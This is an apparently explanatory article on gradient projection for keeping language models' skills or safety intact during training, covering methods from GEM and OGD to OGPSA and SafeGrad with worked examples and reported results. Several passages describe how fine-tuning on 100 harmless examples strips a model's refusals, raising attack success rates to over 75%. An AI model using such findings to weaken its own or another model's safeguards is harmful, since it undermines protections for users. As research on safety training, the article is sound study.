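# Gradient projection for keeping skills and safety intact when language models are trained

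## What does projecting a gradient do, and why might it protect a skill?

Gradient projection is a way to train a neural network towards one goal while limiting the damage to something it already does well. Researchers now apply it to large language models, mostly in safety work. Some want a model to keep its mathematics and coding skills while it learns to refuse dangerous requests, and others want it to keep refusing them while it learns a new task. The technique splits each proposed change to the model into two parts, one along directions that matter for the behaviour being protected and one at right angles to them, and normally discards the first. It comes from earlier work on networks that learn several tasks, either one after another or all at once.

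### How a language model trains

A language model is a function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training uses a loss, a single number that is high when the model does badly on some set of examples. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, showing how the loss changes as that weight changes. The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so a training step multiplies it by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Two different losses usually have different gradients at the same weights, so a step that lowers one loss can raise the other.

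Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model prompts paired with good answers, and its loss falls as those answers become more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a grader scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

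Reinforcement learning usually includes a KL penalty, an extra term in the loss that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate and to keep its answers varied. Unlike this penalty, which discourages drift in general, projection rules out only particular directions of change.

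Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weight matrices fixed and, for each chosen matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. With a width of eight, the setting used in *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 65,536 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

### The damage in both directions

The alignment tax is the general ability a model loses when it is trained to be safe or to follow human preferences. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured it in *SAVeR²*, a paper on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with plain GRPO and a single safety judgement as the reward. Its average over the safety tests rose from 44.03 to 78.65, while its average over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.50 to 61.75. All five scores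 fell, by one point on a set of 500 mathematics problems and by nearly five on both coding tests. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained the same way, lost less than a point.

The damage can also be much more uneven across skills. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on safety data with SFT and then DPO. Its score on StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests, rose from 56.59 to 99.87. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, dropped from 67.28 to 43.25. It lost only about two points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage.

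The size of the safety tax depends on how a model is trained and tested, so developers should measure it rather than assume it, as the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which moves part of the alignment work into the text a model first learns from, reports an average loss of only 2 to 4 points. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that ordinary safety fine-tuning lowers reasoning scores, but that a refined version of the safety data gives comparable safety and keeps more of the reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore goes too far in defining the tax as a sacrifice that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" bring.

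Training on harmless data can also severely damage a model's safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 25 steps on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. This training was harsh enough to lower the model's MMLU score too, from 68.64 to 55.01, and training on the same examples with LoRA left the attack success rate at 2.4%.

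Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a network loses an earlier skill as it learns something new. The term describes a change in behaviour and doesn't specify what survives inside the network. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to zero after this kind of forgetting.

One possible cause of the tax is interference, where a step that improves one loss makes another worse. Projection can only help with interference, but Sun and colleagues, who propose a projection method called OGPSA, also list the choice of data, badly calibrated refusals, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks as sources of the tax.

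### Why a right angle protects

Write θ for the weights, L for the loss on the skill worth keeping, s for the gradient of L, and Δ for a small change to the weights. Then

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ⟨s, Δ⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The formula treats the loss as a straight line near the current weights and ignores its curvature, which is what "first-order" means. For a single small step the error is of the order of the step length squared, though Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that curvature defeats the approximation over a longer run.

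Let a be the gradient of the alignment loss and η the learning rate. An alignment step is Δ = −ηa, so it changes the skill loss by −η⟨s, a⟩. Sun and colleagues derive the same expression in the SAVeR² paper and call it the per-step safety tax. If the inner product is negative, the gradients conflict and the skill loss rises. If it is positive, the alignment step also improves the skill. If it is zero, the gradients are at right angles and the skill loss does not change, to first order.

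A model with two weights can illustrate this. Suppose the alignment gradient is (3, 1), the skill gradient is (−2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. The inner product is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5, which is negative, so the gradients conflict. An ordinary alignment step changes the weights by (−0.3, −0.1), which lowers the alignment loss by 1.0 and raises the skill loss by 0.5.

Projection repairs the conflict by subtracting from a exactly as much of s as a contains:

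p = a − (⟨a, s⟩ / ‖s‖²) s

Here ‖s‖² is the squared length of s, which is the inner product of s with itself. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *SafeGrad*, with the roles swapped so that the projection protects safety. In the example, ‖s‖² is 5, the fraction is −5/5 = −1, and p = (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2). The inner product of (1, 2) with (−2, 1) is zero, as intended. The step is now (−0.1, −0.2).

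| | Vector the step goes against | Change in skill loss | Change in alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without projection | (3, 1) | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| With projection | (1, 2) | 0 | −0.5 |

The alignment loss still falls because the inner product of a with p always equals ‖p‖², which cannot be negative. To first order, the projected step lowers the loss by η‖p‖², which here is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The only exception is p = 0, when the whole gradient lies in the forbidden direction and the projected step is zero. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding statement in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, for a method that trains models to stop refusing harmless questions. Sun and colleagues show that, among all directions at right angles to the protected gradients, the projected one lowers the safety loss fastest.

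Real models have more than one skill worth keeping. Several protected gradients span a subspace, the set of all their weighted sums, and the formula becomes

p = a − U(Uᵀa)

The columns of U form an orthonormal basis of the subspace, meaning that each has length one and they are at right angles to each other. The formula calculates the component of a along each column and subtracts all these components from a. The basis has to be orthonormal because raw gradients overlap, and subtracting the component along each one separately would remove the shared part more than once. OGPSA builds its basis with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which takes the gradients in turn, removes the part of each that earlier ones already cover, and drops any gradient with almost nothing left.

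In the two-weight model, the basis for one skill is the single vector (−2, 1)/√5, and the projected gradient is again (1, 2). If we add a second skill whose gradient lies along a different line, the two gradients span the whole plane, so the projected gradient is zero and alignment stops. A model with billions of weights will not run out of dimensions like this, but it can still have few useful directions left if the ones that would make it safer lie mostly inside the protected subspace.

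### What the protection costs

Projection halved the alignment progress in the example. In general the progress without projection is η‖a‖², and with it η‖p‖². Substituting the formula for p gives

‖p‖² = ‖a‖² − ⟨a, s⟩² / ‖s‖² = ‖a‖² (1 − cos² φ)

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. So the share of progress lost is the squared cosine of that angle. For (3, 1) and (−2, 1) the squared cosine is 25 / (10 × 5) = 0.5, which matches the table. With several protected directions the squared cosines for the basis vectors add up, so each new direction can raise the price but never lower it.

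Projection removes mild conflicts with little loss of progress, because the fraction lost is the square of the cosine between the two gradients. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradient of a user's fine-tuning data and a safety gradient. It was 0.02 when the data held no harmful examples and −0.16 when all the examples were harmful. Even at −0.16, projection gives up only about 2.6% of the progress on the user's data. If the two gradients are equally long, the unprojected step would have raised the safety loss by 16% of the amount by which it lowered the loss on the user's data. The harm grows with the size of the cosine, while the progress lost by avoiding it grows with the cosine squared, and this is probably the best general argument for projection. The argument is weaker for strong conflicts, since projection gives up 81% of the progress at a cosine of −0.9.

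A larger learning rate can recover the lost progress. In the example, raising the rate to 0.2 makes the projected step lower the alignment loss by 1.0 again, with no first-order effect on the skill. But that step is about 1.4 times as long as the original one, and the errors left out of the first-order argument grow with the square of the step's length.

Sun and colleagues derive the same rule for SAVeR² in different notation, but they try to make projection remove less of the safety gradient. They compute the protected gradient from the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient. The math is correct, but this leaves out the examples that the safety step would hurt most.

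### The choices every method makes

The same formula can protect different things. During safety training it protects the model's skills, while during fine-tuning on a new task it protects safety by removing part of the task gradient.

A method also needs a way to find the protected directions. OGPSA and SafeGrad use gradients, as in the example. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the inputs that reach each layer when the model works on general tasks. If K holds those inputs as columns and W is the layer's weight matrix, any change Δ to W with ΔK = 0 leaves the layer's output on them the same, because (W + Δ)K = WK. Hsu and colleagues need no data. They subtract the weights of an unaligned base model from those of its aligned version and treat the difference as a marker of safety. They then reverse the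 usual projection by keeping the part of the update inside the marked subspace and discarding the rest, because they suspect that updates that stray from it erode safety.

| Method | Authors | Protects | Source of the directions | When it projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGPSA | Sun and colleagues | Skills | Gradients on general tasks | Every step |
| NSPO | Niu and colleagues | Skills | Layer inputs on general tasks | Every step |
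| SAVeR² | Sun and colleagues | Reasoning | Gradient on reasoning tasks | Only under conflict |
| SafeGrad | Yi and colleagues | Safety | Gradient on safety examples | Only under conflict |
| Safe LoRA | Hsu and colleagues | Safety | Aligned minus base weights | Once, after training, in layers below a similarity threshold |

Flipping the skill gradient in the example to (2, −1) shows why the last column matters. The ordinary alignment step now lowers the skill loss by 0.5. A method that always projects still turns (3, 1) into (1, 2), which loses that improvement and half the alignment progress. A method that projects only when the gradients conflict leaves the step unchanged. Methods that rely on layer inputs can't project selectively in this way, because the inputs show which changes would alter a layer's output but not whether they would help.

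Projecting only when gradients conflict is risky because the damage may come without a visible conflict. Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled the gradient of openly harmful data, and fine-tuned on the 100 that resembled it least. The attack success rate still reached 52.7%, or 66.7% with a second ranking method, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. So conflict made the collapse worse but was not necessary for it, and an absence of conflict at the start is poor evidence that a dataset is safe to train on. The result does not quite refute conditional projection, because Guo and colleagues chose the examples before training, whereas SafeGrad checks for conflict at every step and could catch one that develops along the way.

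## Where did the projection rules come from?

Most of the projection rules come from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. One comes from multi-task learning, in which a network trains on several tasks at once. The inventors tested these rules mainly on image classifiers, and in one case also on simulated robots. The networks they used were hundreds or thousands of times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter language model.

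Researchers usually test these methods on a series of tasks made from one dataset. With MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they make new tasks by rotating the images or scrambling the pixels in a fixed way. They split CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into tasks of five or ten classes each. They report the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training, and the backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on each old task since the network finished learning it. Negative backward transfer means the network has forgotten some of what it learned.

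### Correcting a step only when it would do harm

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced a method known as GEM that keeps a few examples from every old task. At each step it computes the gradient g of the new task and a gradient g_k on the stored examples of each old task k. If g conflicts with any g_k, GEM replaces g with the nearest vector g̃ that harms none of the old tasks:

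minimize ‖g − g̃‖² subject to ⟨g̃, g_k⟩ ≥ 0 for every old task k

The constraints are inequalities, so a step may still improve an old task. The solution always has the form g̃ = g + Σ v_k g_k with no v_k below zero, so Lopez-Paz and Ranzato solve an equivalent problem with one unknown per old task instead of one per network weight. The added terms mix in just enough training on the old tasks to stop their losses from rising. In their experiments they also added 0.5 to each v_k, which favours steps that improve the old tasks, so their results do not measure projection alone.

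On 20 rotated-digit tasks, with each example seen once, GEM reached an average accuracy of 86% and a backward transfer of +5 points. The same network reached 53% without protection and 83% when it trained on all the tasks shuffled together. On CIFAR-100, GEM's accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored examples to 65.4% with 5,120. Its main drawback is that it has to compute a gradient for every old task at every step.

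*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) reduced this computation by replacing the separate constraints with a single one. A-GEM draws a random batch from all the stored examples and computes one reference gradient, g_ref, from it. If g conflicts with g_ref, A-GEM subtracts the component of g along g_ref, using the formula from the two-weight example. Otherwise it leaves g unchanged. SafeGrad uses the same rule, with a safety gradient as the reference.

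A-GEM scored 62.3% on 17 CIFAR-100 tasks, compared with 61.2% for GEM and 42.9% for an unprotected network. In Chaudhry and colleagues' timings, it was roughly 12 times faster than GEM on CIFAR-100 (449 seconds against 5,238) and 7 times faster on MNIST (477 seconds against 3,442), although they describe it as about 100 times faster.

A-GEM can miss harm to a single task because it checks only the average of the old tasks' gradients. Suppose two old tasks have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the new gradient is (−1, 2). The average old gradient is (0.5, 0.5), and its inner product with the new one is +0.5. A-GEM therefore changes nothing, and the first task's loss rises. GEM would correct the gradient to (0, 2). On the stored CIFAR-100 examples, the worst forgetting of any one task was 15 points with A-GEM and 5 with GEM, but on new test images it was 15 and 14. A single averaged gradient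 would protect poorly against the uneven damage that Sun and colleagues found in Llama.

### Several tasks at once

In multi-task learning, all the tasks are trained together, so there is no old task to protect. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a rule that treats all tasks the same way, called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". It compares each task's gradient with each of the others in random order. Whenever the inner product is negative, it subtracts from the task's gradient the component along the other gradient. It then adds up the resulting gradients.

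In the two-weight model from before, the alignment gradient (3, 1) becomes (1, 2) and the skill gradient (−2, 1) becomes (−0.5, 1.5). Their sum is (0.5, 3.5). At a learning rate of 0.1, a step against this sum lowers the alignment loss by 0.5 and the skill loss by 0.25. A step against the sum of the original gradients, (1, 2), would also lower the alignment loss by 0.5 but would leave the skill loss unchanged. Ordinary training with weights of 1.5 and 2 on the two losses would take the same step as PCGrad, because 1.5 × (3, 1) + 2 × (−2, 1) also equals (0.5, 3.5). *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves the general result that PCGrad amounts to reweighting the losses at every step.

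When there are three or more tasks, a later pairwise correction in PCGrad can undo an earlier one. If a gradient has been made perpendicular to g₁, correcting it against g₂ makes it conflict with g₁ again whenever g₁ and g₂ conflict. PCGrad applies the corrections in random order, which at least prevents the same task's correction from always coming last. GEM avoids the problem by imposing all its constraints together.

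Yu and colleagues don't regard conflict as harmful in itself, since the average gradient still lowers the average loss. They expect trouble when conflict coincides with a large difference in length between the gradients and with high curvature. One task then dominates the step, and the straight-line approximation overstates its gain and understates the other task's loss. For two tasks, they prove that one PCGrad step leaves the total loss no higher than one ordinary step if three conditions hold:

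- cos φ ≤ −2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²), where φ is the angle between the gradients
- ℓ ≥ ξC, where ℓ is a lower bound on the curvature along the step, C is an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change, and ξ = (1 − cos² φ) ‖g₁ − g₂‖² / ‖g₁ + g₂‖²
- the learning rate is at least 2 / (ℓ − ξC)

The first condition is hard to meet. If the gradients are equally long, they must point in exactly opposite directions. At a cosine of −0.16, the value Yi and colleagues measured for wholly harmful data, one gradient would have to be about 12 times as long as the other. The third condition is unusual because it sets a minimum learning rate. That minimum is never below 2/C, the point beyond which ordinary gradient descent loses its standard guarantee of lowering the loss. So the theorem favours PCGrad only where ordinary steps are already long enough to risk raising the loss. Another theorem in the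 same paper, on convergence for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, requires a learning rate of at most 1/C, so no learning rate satisfies both theorems. The three conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and PCGrad may well help outside them, but they give little support for using it with small steps.

The experimental results were better than the theory. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, a reinforcement learner with PCGrad solved every task in a 10-task set and about 70% of the tasks in a 50-task set. A single policy trained without PCGrad failed to learn half of the tasks in either set. Separate learners eventually did as well as PCGrad, but they needed about 2 million more samples on the 10-task set and 15 million more on the 50-task set. On CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks, PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. Yu and colleagues also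 tracked the first 100 iterations of training on two of the robot tasks and found that conflicting gradients, gradients of unequal size and high curvature often did occur together.

### Staying at right angles to stored gradients

GEM and A-GEM need old examples throughout training, which is a problem if the data is private or no longer available. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, stored gradients instead. When a task ends, their method, OGD, computes gradients on a sample of its examples and uses the Gram–Schmidt procedure to turn them into perpendicular vectors of length one. In later tasks, OGD replaces each new gradient a with its projection a − U(Uᵀa), where the columns of U are these vectors, whether or not a conflicts with the stored gradients. This is reasonable because OGD protects the network's outputs, and changing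 them in either direction departs from what the network had learned.

The stored vectors are gradients of the output scores, usually the score of the correct class, not of the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the outputs multiplied by the prediction error, so it is close to zero on examples the network has learned well. Farajtabar and colleagues argue that loss gradients therefore carry little information about the knowledge worth keeping. The same concern applies to OGPSA, which protects skills in much the same way but uses loss gradients.

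OGD computes each gradient once, using the network's weights at the end of the old task, and assumes that the gradient stays roughly correct as the weights change. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* that OGD resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealized setting where the outputs are close to a linear function of the weights and the stored gradients stay accurate. Real networks leave that regime. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates made OGD worse, and that every method they tried failed badly when tasks were very different, such as digits rotated by more than 90 degrees.

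Their results don't show that unconditional projection is better than A-GEM's conditional projection. After training on five scrambled-digit tasks, accuracy on the first was 79.5% with OGD, 85.5% with A-GEM and 60.6% with no protection. When each task contained two different digits, accuracy on the first task was 98.6% with OGD and 92.9% with A-GEM. The comparison also gave OGD more memory. Each method could store 200 items, but A-GEM stored MNIST images of 784 numbers each, while OGD stored gradients of nearly 90,000.

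OGD's main weakness is the memory and computation it needs. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that with N stored gradients and P weights, both the memory and the extra computation per step grow as N × P. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 200 full gradients would contain 1.4 trillion numbers.

### Why layer inputs are enough

A linear layer offers a much cheaper description of the same directions. If the layer has weight matrix W and input x, its output is Wx, and the gradient of any loss with respect to W is

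δxᵀ

where δ lists how the loss changes with each output. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x. Over many examples the gradient is a sum of such matrices, so its rows are weighted sums of the layer's inputs. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, built their method, GPM, on this fact, and showed that it also holds for the convolutional layers of image networks, with small patches of the image as the inputs.

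The inner product of a weight change Δ with that gradient is δᵀ(Δx), which is zero for every δ if Δx = 0. A change that leaves the layer's output on an input unchanged is therefore orthogonal to the gradient of every possible loss on that input, so finding it doesn't require the old labels or the old loss. The protection is also exact for steps of any length. However, it rules out more changes. In a layer with m outputs, one stored input rules out m directions, compared with one direction for a stored gradient.

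GPM finds the important inputs once, after each task. It passes a random sample of the task's examples through the network and collects the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix R. It then applies singular value decomposition, which splits R into perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the inputs' total squared length each one explains. GPM keeps the smallest number of top directions that together explain a chosen share, such as 95% or 99%. With those directions as the columns of M, it changes each later gradient G, written as a matrix with the same shape as W, to

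G − GMMᵀ

After the next task, GPM first removes from the new inputs whatever M already covers, and then adds the directions it still needs.

On ten scrambled-digit tasks, GPM averaged 93.9%, against 82.6% for OGD, and used about 400 times less memory. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks it reached 72.5% with no measurable forgetting, while a network trained on all ten together reached 79.6%. The seven-point gap probably reflects the difficulty of learning new tasks in the directions that remain. Saha and colleagues also trained a network on five quite different image datasets in turn, after which 78% of the gradient space was closed to new updates, and the network can learn nothing more once the rest is closed too.

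In most of these tests, each task had its own final classifier, which GPM left unconstrained, and the network was told which task it faced. A language model has one output layer for all tasks and has to infer the task from the prompt. Saha and colleagues also ran a harder test in which the network had to choose among the classes of all tasks, and there a method that replayed old data beat GPM.

### A smaller matrix with the same null space

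To protect a layer completely, a method needs the null space of its old inputs, meaning the changes Δ with ΔK = 0, where K has one column per input. K can be enormous, because each example adds at least one column. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, avoided storing it. Their method, Adam-NSCL, uses the uncentered covariance of the inputs, which is KKᵀ divided by the number of columns. ("Uncentered" means that nobody subtracts the mean first.)

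The two matrices allow exactly the same changes. If ΔK = 0, then ΔKKᵀ = 0 as well. Conversely, suppose ΔKKᵀ = 0. Multiplying on the right by Δᵀ gives

ΔKKᵀΔᵀ = (ΔK)(ΔK)ᵀ = 0

The diagonal entries of (ΔK)(ΔK)ᵀ are the squared lengths of the rows of ΔK. They are all zero, so ΔK = 0.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and a million input vectors, K has about 4.1 billion entries and KKᵀ has fewer than 17 million. KKᵀ is also a running sum of the products xxᵀ, so a program can add each input's product and then discard the input. The eigenvectors of KKᵀ are the left singular vectors of K, which include the directions that GPM uses, and the eigenvalues are the squares of K's singular values. This is why *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) also works from the covariance alone.

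Real inputs usually spread at least slightly in every direction, so the exact null space may contain only Δ = 0. Wang and colleagues therefore use an approximate null space, made up of the directions whose singular values in the covariance are at most *a* times the smallest, with *a* between 10 and 50. A larger *a* leaves more room to learn but causes more forgetting. On 25 tasks from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, raising *a* from 10 to 50 worsened backward transfer from −6.1 to −11.6 points and lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 57.1%. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, the same change worsened backward transfer only from −1.6 to −3.0 points and raised accuracy from 73.8% to 75.0%.

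*LibContinual* (2025) describes Adam-NSCL's covariance projection as easier to interpret geometrically than GPM's, and notes that both restrict new learning. For one old task, the two projections are the same operation if they cut the list of directions at the same place, because GPM removes the directions above the cut and Adam-NSCL keeps those below it. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) loosened the restriction on new learning by combining the null spaces of old and current tasks and adding a distillation loss, and beat Adam-NSCL by 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy.

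A more important difference is when the projection happens. Adam, a common optimizer, rescales each weight's step by a running average of the size of its past gradients, which can turn a safe direction into a harmful one. In the two-weight example, the projected gradient (1, 2) is at right angles to the skill gradient (−2, 1). But Adam's first step makes both entries about the same size, roughly (1, 1). The inner product of (1, 1) with (−2, 1) is −1, so the skill loss rises again. Adam-NSCL therefore applies the projection after Adam has computed its step, while PCGrad corrects the gradient before passing it to the optimizer.

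Projecting last secures the protection but, with Adam, loses the guarantee that the new task's loss will fall. Wang and colleagues' proof of that guarantee treats the optimizer's step as if it were the gradient, which Adam's step is not. Their evidence that learning continues comes from experiments, in which training loss fell on every new task.

### From image classifiers to language models

*AlphaEdit* (2024) brought the null-space constraint to language models, for a job called model editing. An editor changes a particular fact in a model, such as who holds an office, by altering a weight matrix directly instead of running ordinary training. The danger is the same as in continual learning, since the alteration can disturb facts that should stay as they are. Let K₀ hold the layer's inputs for the knowledge to be kept, and let Π be the matrix that projects onto the null space of K₀K₀ᵀ. The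 editor adds ΔΠ to the weights in place of Δ, and

(W + ΔΠ)K₀ = WK₀

The covariance is especially useful here because every token of text (a word or part of a word) gives each layer another input vector, so K₀ grows quickly. Linear layers hold most of a language model's weights, so the rule can apply to most of the model. But its guarantee covers only inputs in the span of K₀ and doesn't extend to knowledge the sample missed. NSPO uses the same equation to protect general skills during safety training, which changes the weights over many steps rather than in a single edit.

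In the table, P is the number of weights, T the number of tasks, N the number of stored gradients and d the number of inputs to a layer. The memory figures exclude the network.

| Rule | What it protects | Source of the directions | Memory | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Loss on each old task | Gradients on stored examples | About P × T, plus the examples | Only under conflict |
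| A-GEM | Average loss on old tasks | One gradient on a random batch of stored examples | About P, plus the examples | Only under conflict |
| PCGrad | Loss on every current task | The tasks' current gradients | About P × T | Only under conflict |
| OGD | Outputs on old examples | Stored gradients of the outputs | N × P | Every step |
| GPM | Layer outputs on old tasks | Top singular vectors of layer inputs | At most d × d per layer | Every step |
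| Adam-NSCL | Layer outputs on old tasks | Approximate null space of the input covariance | About d × d per layer | Every step, after the optimizer |
| AlphaEdit | Layer outputs for facts to be kept | Null space of the input covariance | About d × d per edited layer | Every edit |

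## Can safety training avoid directions marked by the gradients of general tasks?

OGD has to store many gradients from each old task, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. In February 2026, Sun and colleagues at Tsinghua University released Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), which uses only two gradients. It computes one average gradient for each general ability it should protect and removes those directions from every safety step.

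### The algorithm

A developer first picks a small reference dataset for each ability. Sun and colleagues used 200 examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with scored answers, to represent helpfulness. Another 200 from HaluEval, which contrasts correct answers with invented ones, represent truthfulness. Training then goes as follows:

1. Every K steps, compute the gradient of the loss on a batch from each reference dataset, using the current weights.
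2. Turn these gradients into an orthonormal basis U with the Gram–Schmidt procedure. If what remains of a gradient after subtracting the earlier directions is shorter than a threshold δ, leave it out.
3. At every step, compute the safety gradient a and replace it with p = a − U(Uᵀa).
4. Take the training step against p.

Suppose a model has three weights and the reference gradients are (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The first gives the unit vector (1, 0, 0). Removing the second gradient's component along that vector leaves (0, 1, 0). Removing the components of a safety gradient (3, 1, 2) along both vectors then leaves (0, 0, 2).

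If we add a third reference gradient, (1, 2, 0.01), which is almost a combination of the first two, Gram–Schmidt reduces it to (0, 0, 0.01). Scaling that remainder to length one would give (0, 0, 1) and block the only direction the safety update has left. The threshold keeps such a small remainder, which may be only sampling noise, from becoming a fully protected direction.

Sun and colleagues set K to 30 for SFT and 5 for DPO. With 10,000 safety examples in batches of 128, three passes of SFT take about 235 steps and one pass of DPO takes about 79, so a run computes the basis about 8 times in SFT and 16 times in DPO. The protected directions go slightly out of date between computations.

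### The steepest allowed step

The proof that p is the steepest step at right angles to the reference gradients takes only a few lines. Split the safety gradient into a = a∥ + p, where a∥ lies inside the protected subspace and p is at right angles to it. Let v be any allowed direction of length one. Since v is at right angles to a∥,

⟨a, v⟩ = ⟨a∥, v⟩ + ⟨p, v⟩ = ⟨p, v⟩ ≥ −‖p‖

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the absolute value of the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The bound is reached only when v = −p/‖p‖, so this is the steepest allowed direction.

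The proof's guarantee covers only the reference losses. IFEval, for example, is not used to build the basis, so the proof does not guarantee that its score will hold. The proof also compares only steps that leave every reference loss unchanged. GEM's inequality constraints would also allow steps that reduce those losses, and some of these might lower the safety loss faster. Sun and colleagues describe the result as local and claim no global guarantee for safety or general ability.

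Their experiments don't take exactly this step either. The training commands in *OGPSA*, the code repository of Sun, Zhang and colleagues, use gradient clipping and AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Clipping shortens the whole gradient without changing its direction, so it preserves the right angle. AdamW rescales each weight's step separately, which can bring back a component that the projection removed, as the two-weight example showed. The published DPO command also lists only UltraFeedback as reference data, which would give a basis of one direction instead of two.

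Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, had already reported that Adam undoes this kind of protection. Their agents learned several games in turn and forgot earlier ones when projected gradients went through Adam. They fixed this by projecting Adam's output.

Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Projection shrinks both averages in the protected directions, so the division partly restores what the projection removed. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, using a 256-million-parameter language model that learned eight text domains in sequence. The model's forgetting score was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 with the projected gradient in both averages, and 9.1 with the raw gradient in the second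 average. They removed only half of the protected component, whereas OGPSA removes all of it, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But OGPSA's scores are evidence about projection combined with AdamW, which the proposition does not cover.

### How it differs from GPM

Sun and colleagues don't claim that the projection is new. They distinguish OGPSA from GEM and GPM by its purpose, which is to preserve broad abilities as alignment moves from SFT to DPO, whereas the older methods protect particular past tasks trained with one kind of loss. This distinction is weaker for GPM than for GEM, because GPM's protection doesn't depend on which loss comes next.

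The two methods differ much more in how many directions they block. GPM blocks thousands of directions in a large layer for every stored input, whereas OGPSA's two gradients block only two directions in the entire model. OGPSA therefore restricts safety training far less but also gives far less protection against damage. A random safety gradient would barely overlap with two directions among billions, so OGPSA can help only if real safety gradients overlap with them much more than random ones would.

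### What the experiments found

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful prompts and answers. They used SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals used as the good answers, and for DPO the rejected answer was the most unsafe one in the original data.

The refusals chosen for training may have caused some of the safety tax. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that reasoning models lose ability when they imitate fixed demonstrations, especially ones written by people or other models. They had each model write its own answers during training, while a frozen copy of the model, given a safety instruction, supplied the target probabilities for every token. This gave a better balance of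 safety and reasoning than fixed demonstrations, with the largest gains on the smaller models. Projection does not change the training answers, so it does not address this cause of the tax.

Four tests measure safety. Three of them, XSTest, WildChat and a set of prompts about stereotypes, measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. The fourth, StrongReject, scores the model's answers to requests disguised by two jailbreak methods. The six general tests are SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU, IFEval, HHH (choosing the more helpful, honest and harmless answer) and AdvGLUE (language tasks with deliberately misleading changes to the text).

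Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with three other remedies: replay, which mixed 10,000 UltraFeedback examples into the safety data; merging, which averaged the weights of the original and safety-trained models; and LoRA. The table shows results after SFT followed by DPO, with unweighted averages of the individual scores.

| Model and run | Safety average | General average | WildChat | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval |
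|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
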